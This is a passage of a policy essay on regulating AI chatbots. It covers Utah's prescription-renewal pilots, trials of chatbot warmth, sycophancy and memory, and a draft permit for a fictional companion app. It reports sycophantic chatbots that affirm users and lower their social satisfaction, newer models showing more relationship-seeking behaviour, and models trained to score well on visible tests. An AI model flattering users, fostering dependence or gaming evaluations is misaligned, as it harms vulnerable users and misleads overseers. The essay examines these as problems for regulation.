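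In Utah, Legion's AI system must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This protects patients as long as the detection works, so Utah most needs evidence of how often it fails. In newer pilots, where the AI can recommend treatment as well as renew it, Utah requires a record with no cases where the AI should have stopped but didn't before physicians can reduce their checks. That is a good condition, but someone has to contact a sample of patients to find the pregnancies the AI never detected.

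The newer pilots also set out more clearly what happens after a severe adverse event. The company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every case. Under the Doctronic agreement, the office could ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and cancel the agreement if the plan was inadequate. Returning to full checks is a good penalty short of cancellation, because patients keep the service while the company loses the savings it hoped to make.

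The office publishes more than its counterparts in most of the other schemes. It posts every agreement and some summaries of results, and reports to legislators each year. It says outside firms and academic organisations examine decision records with patients' identities removed. The monthly reports go to the office, but people can request them under the state's public records law.

Physicians have objected to how the state made these decisions. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for the programme to be suspended, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined because physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed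 to renew prescriptions?* The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in a commentary described by TechTarget that vendors may make large changes to a tool after it is accepted, without the scrutiny it first received.

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In October 2026 the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

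To turn these agreements into full conditional permits, Utah would need to ask what happens to patients and compare the results with a baseline. Pharmacy records could show, for example, whether Doctronic's patients run out of medicine less often than similar patients at ordinary clinics, and whether this is also true of patients over 75. Hospital records could allow the same comparisons for serious side effects. Because the state has no obligation to extend the agreements, it could make both studies a condition of an extension.

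Companies that don't need the state's help would be harder to reach. Doctronic signed an agreement because state rules would otherwise have stopped its AI from renewing prescriptions. A companion app that comforts depressed teenagers without offering anything that counts as therapy needs no such agreement. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits what they can do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, but a company can meet both duties without finding out whether its users are getting better or worse.

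## Drafting such a permit for an AI chatbot

A company that launches a companion chatbot without a permit will usually still test it first. It can write thousands of difficult conversations, let the model reply, and have clinicians or another AI model grade the replies. These tests are quick and repeatable, and they catch many bad replies before users see them. But they examine only the replies, and a regulator worried about vulnerable users wants to know how talking to the chatbot every evening for months affects people.

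### What testing before release misses

Some effects appear only with repeated use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A month with a warm version still left people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, where people had a single conversation, the warm versions had no clear effect on that inclination a month later. A company that tested only first conversations would have learned that users liked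 the warm versions, but would have missed the effect of regular use on their desire for AI companionship.

Sycophantic chatbots, which readily affirm whatever users think, can also have slow effects that graders could not find by looking at one reply at a time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers found no clear change in how much time people spent with others.

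Test conversations may also differ from those that people in distress actually have. A test writer might have the user announce a suicide plan in the first message, while a real teenager might hint at one after forty messages about homework. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets. People also change how they ask as they get used to a model.

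A test also cannot show how common a harm is. If a model mishandles 9 per cent of hard conversations, the amount of harm depends on whether a thousand or a million people have such conversations each week. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, therefore urged governments to collect data on how people use AI and link that data to incidents. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, complained that AI companies let researchers probe their products for faults but told them nothing about how people used those products.

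### What developers can measure in use

OpenAI has since reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* noted that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two rates came to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

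Rates this low are hard to measure. If a detection system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, it would add about 0.05 percentage points to the measured rate, which is most of the reported rate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms are a problem and warned that future figures might not be comparable. The figures also lack a comparison group. Many people are suicidal without using a chatbot, so the rates show how many users need a good reply but not whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

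A company can produce such figures without its staff reading private messages. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and kept only the labels, such as whether a user was seeking support. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. But logs don't record the user's circumstances outside the chat. As Nicholas pointed out, a request for help with an email about an unpaid debt looks the same whether the user is owed the money or is running a scam.

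To learn whether a chatbot changes people, researchers have to follow them over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's test of a memory feature. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who already used Character.AI.

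| Study | Participants at the start | Length | Share who finished | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 American adults | 4 weeks | 39% | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and three kinds of topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | 89% | Warm or cold manner, memory on or off, and emotional or political topics |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 1,107 paid volunteers | 5 days | 90% | Memory of earlier conversations, a profile from a survey, or neither |
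| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 Character.AI users | About 12 months | 37% | Heavier and lighter users, without random assignment |

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month than people who used it less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every participant had a chatbot, so the fall could reflect the holidays or the season rather than chatbot use.

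Fang and colleagues also reported that voice was better than text for people who spent the same amount of time chatting. But people with the engaging voice talked for about six minutes a day and those with text for about four, so adjusting for time loses some of the benefit of random assignment and makes the comparison less reliable. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which is the safer reading.

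A trial can compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Loneliness did not differ overall between the two groups, and the word games were more habit-forming. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

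The Character.AI survey lasted long enough to find slow changes. People who kept using the service heavily tended to have lower wellbeing, mainly because they also spent less time with other people in person. But Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with others and later wellbeing at the same time, so they could not tell which came first. They also lost nearly two-thirds of their participants.

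Memory has had little effect in trials. Kirk and colleagues found that after four weeks it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but did not affect their emotional or social health. In the DeepMind trial, it did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. People with personalisation may have told the chatbot more about themselves, averaging 3.34 disclosures compared with 3.04 without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They didn't report disclosing more, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected this possible effect.

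These results are reassuring about the average adult, but they can't rule out rare harm. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect an average change of 0.3 standard deviations. If memory caused a severe decline of two standard deviations in one user in 200, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations.

### The draft permit

Suppose a company runs Juniper, a fictional companion chatbot with 2 million users, 160,000 of them under 18. The company wants to add a memory feature that carries personal details from one conversation to the next. A permit could set these terms.

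1. Who needs the permit. Any company whose chatbot keeps up personal conversations with the same users over time needs one, whether or not the company claims to treat an illness.
2. Which users the evidence must cover. The study covers users under 18, with separate results for those under 16 and for those who were already depressed when it began.
3. What question the evidence must answer. Over six months, does memory increase the share of minors whose mental health seriously declines, compared with minors who use Juniper without memory? A serious decline means self-harm that needs medical care, or a large worsening on an established questionnaire that a clinician confirms. The regulator appoints an independent body to run the study at the company's expense.
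4. By when. Recruitment takes the first three months. A random half of the minors who join then get memory, and the other half get it six months later unless the study has found harm. Results are due in month 12 and the permit expires in month 18. Minors outside the study don't get memory until the results are in.
5. What the public gets to see. The independent body publishes its plan before recruitment, the numbers invited, enrolled and still taking part every quarter, and the result within 30 days. The company publishes quarterly rates of conversations with signs of suicidal planning, along with the error rate of its detection method.
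6. What follows if the evidence is late or bad. A missed milestone brings a daily fine tied to revenue. If the company's delay means there is no result by month 12, it can't add features for users of any age, and if there is still none by month 18, the permit expires. If memory fails the test, the company must switch it off for minors.

The freeze on new features also covers adults because minors are only 8 per cent of Juniper's users, and a company could easily tolerate a penalty that affected only them.

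The permit also has to define failure. Suppose 1 per cent of minors without memory are expected to decline seriously, and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 1.5 per cent. Memory could fail if the study finds a statistically significant increase, and pass if the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out an increase of half a percentage point or more. With 7,900 minors in each group, a feature that raised the rate to 1.5 per cent would fail about 80 per cent of the time, and a harmless one would pass almost 90 per cent of the time. A result that meets neither criterion is unresolved, and memory should stay off for minors outside the study until further evidence resolves it.

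Switching memory off could itself upset people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44 per cent of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot at the end, though it took extra time. Juniper's users should therefore get notice and a copy of what the chatbot remembers about them. The company will also need trained staff while the study runs. If Juniper's users show signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as ChatGPT's, 0.15 per cent, about 3,000 would do so each week, including 240 minors. The number could be higher because a companion chatbot may attract more such users than a general one.

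### Whether Juniper has enough young users

The study needs about 15,800 completed records, by the usual sample-size formula. If 20 per cent of the invited minors join, with a parent's permission where necessary, and 60 per cent of those finish, 12 per cent of invitations will produce a completed record. The company must therefore invite about 132,000 minors, more than four in five of the minors who use its chatbot.

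Inviting all 160,000 would produce 19,200 records, which leaves little to spare. There will be only 15,360 if 16 per cent join, or if a fifth of the invitations go unseen because the accounts are dormant. If only 39 per cent finish, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, there will be about 12,500, and the chance of detecting the rise will fall from 80 to about 71 per cent.

Published completion rates aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. Fang and colleagues required a daily task and excluded people who skipped three days in a row, whereas Juniper's study could use just a few questionnaires. The trials that kept about 90 per cent of their participants were short and involved adults, but Juniper's study would follow teenagers for six months. With linked health records, researchers could learn about hospital treatment for self-harm even if a participant stopped answering.

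Harms would be much harder to detect in the subgroups. If a tenth of the participants were already depressed, they would provide at most about 960 records in each group. Even if 5 per cent of them were expected to decline seriously without memory, the study could reliably detect only a rise to about 8 per cent or more. The permit should still require separate results for these participants, because the study would detect a large harm.

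At the earlier assumed prices of 50p to contact someone and £20 to follow them, the study would cost about £590,000, or 30p for each of Juniper's users, which a company of this size can afford. A firm with a tenth as many users couldn't run the study however much it spent, because it would have only 16,000 minors. It would get about 1,900 records, enough to detect an increase only if the rate nearly tripled, from 1 to about 2.75 per cent.

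Nine such firms could pool enough records, but only if they introduced similar memory features at about the same time and used the same questionnaires. The regulator would have to organise this before any of them launched. Even then, the pooled study would be good evidence about memory features in general but weak evidence about any one firm's version.

### Objections to the draft

AI companies replace their models before a study like this can finish. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Juniper's study avoids part of the problem by testing a feature instead of a model. The comparison stays fair as long as both groups get every new model on the same day.

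A memory that was harmless with one model might be harmful with the next. In tests of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, Kirk and colleagues found that newer ones scored higher for relationship-seeking behavior, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The permit could require the company to run such a test on every new model and repeat the study if the score changes by more than an agreed amount. This could miss some important changes, but it is better than repeating the study after every update or never repeating it.

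A second difficulty is that people use several chatbots. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 35 per cent of participants used other AI assistants more than a few times a week. Because users get Juniper's memory in random order, both groups should use other chatbots about equally at the start, so outside use is unlikely to produce a false alarm. Akbulut and colleagues also found that their results held after they accounted for outside use.

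Use of other chatbots can hide a real effect, though. Suppose a third of the group without memory uses another chatbot whose memory does the same harm. That group's rate will be about 1.17 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the study will need about 37,900 records. At the assumed rates of joining and finishing, the company would have to invite 316,000 minors, nearly twice as many as it has. The researchers should therefore ask participants which other chatbots they use, and the regulator should treat a null result with caution if many of them name a similar product. A single company's study also can't show how chatbots in general affect teenagers. That would require a survey of teenagers as a whole, including those who don't use chatbots.

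The permit may also tempt the company to look less thoroughly for harm. Suppose 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning. If the company replaces a detector that finds 90 per cent of them with one that finds 60 per cent, its published rate falls from 0.135 to 0.09 per cent even though no user is better off. To prevent this, the independent body could regularly give the company conversations that clinicians have labelled, and publish the share of those showing suicidal planning that the detector finds. The labels would be imperfect. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

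The company could also escape the study by banning minors. If the ban worked, that would be reasonable, since nobody is entitled to a companion chatbot. But if 40 per cent of Juniper's minors returned by giving a false age, the company would have 64,000 young users and no duty to study them. The permit should therefore require an independent survey to estimate how many minors still use the product, and keep the study compulsory until the number is very low.

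A ban can also do harm that nobody measures. After researchers found that chatbots gave wrong information about elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. Nicholas observed that, without data on use, nobody could tell whether this had reduced misinformation or made it harder for people to inform themselves. Similarly, teenagers who leave Juniper might talk to friends instead, or find a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

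The hardest objection is that general-purpose systems have no single use to license. Kirk and colleagues found that 68 per cent of British adults who had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, while 5 per cent had used a dedicated companion. A permit for companion apps alone would therefore miss most of the activity it was meant to cover. Risk management normally starts from a product's intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that decision-makers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse of general-purpose systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

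One answer is to license a use once enough people have adopted it. Suppose a general assistant has 50 million users and 8 per cent of them turn to it for emotional support every week, the same share of British adults that Kirk and colleagues found using AI this way. That would be 4 million people, twice Juniper's total. The company could estimate the number with classifiers like those OpenAI used, and above a set threshold it would need a permit for that use. The permit would not cover the assistant's coding or translation. For decisions about people, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) similarly recommends that institutions rely on AI only as far as the evidence supports, and narrow the permitted use when the evidence fails.

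This answer doesn't work for models that people can download and run on their own computers. As Stein and colleagues pointed out, data on their use would be difficult to collect at scale. There would also be no permit holder to enrol users or switch the memory off.

### Checking whether test scores predict harm

Results from use could also improve the tests that companies run before release. In October 2025, OpenAI reported how an update to its GPT-5 model had performed on difficult test conversations and in ordinary use, which allows a first comparison of the two. The table shows the percentage reduction in the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The figures in the test column are calculated from the scores before and after the update. For example, if acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent, unacceptable ones fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent.

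| Subject of the conversation | Fall in bad replies on the test | Estimated fall in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94% | 80% |

The test exaggerated the improvement for two subjects and came close for the third. Some mismatch is expected, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations and said the test's error rates did not represent ordinary use. But a company that looked only at the test would have thought it had made much more progress on psychosis than on suicide, when the estimated progress in ordinary use was the same. Both columns also measure the quality of replies, which is a surrogate for what happens to users.

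Research on chatbot memory shows how a plausible chain of surrogates can mislead. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with memory, found that memory made their replies more deferential and agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people less satisfied with their social lives. Together, these findings would suggest that memory harms users, but the two trials that switched memory on at random found mostly no effect. Perhaps memory makes chatbots only slightly more sycophantic, or perhaps harm takes longer than a month to appear. Either way, the benchmark score alone is a poor basis for banning or allowing memory.

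Juniper's study could test the link directly. Before launch, the company would record the chatbot's benchmark scores with and without memory. If memory makes the score worse, the study would show whether more minors also got worse with memory. With participants' consent, researchers could then read the conversations of those who got worse, look for failures the benchmark missed, and add similar conversations to it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues likewise want findings from use to shape the next round of tests.

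Researchers should compare groups of users randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot, rather than simply check whether the users who received the worst replies also fared worst. People in severe distress have harder conversations, so they will tend to get worse replies and to do badly later, even if the replies make no difference.

A single study provides only one such comparison, and a benchmark could predict its result by luck. A regulator that issues many permits could collect ten or twenty comparisons and check whether the features with the worst benchmark scores also did the most harm. Since each study measures the change in harm only to within about a third of a percentage point, even twenty would reveal a link only if it were fairly strong. The link may also not be linear. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm chatbots produced more attachment than either cold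 or extremely warm ones, so a benchmark that gave worse scores to warmer chatbots would rank some of them wrongly.

If a benchmark predicted harm well across many studies, a regulator could accept its results in place of a new study for small updates. The regulator would have to keep some of the test conversations secret and run occasional full studies to check that the benchmark still predicted harm, because companies may train their models to do well on any test they can see.
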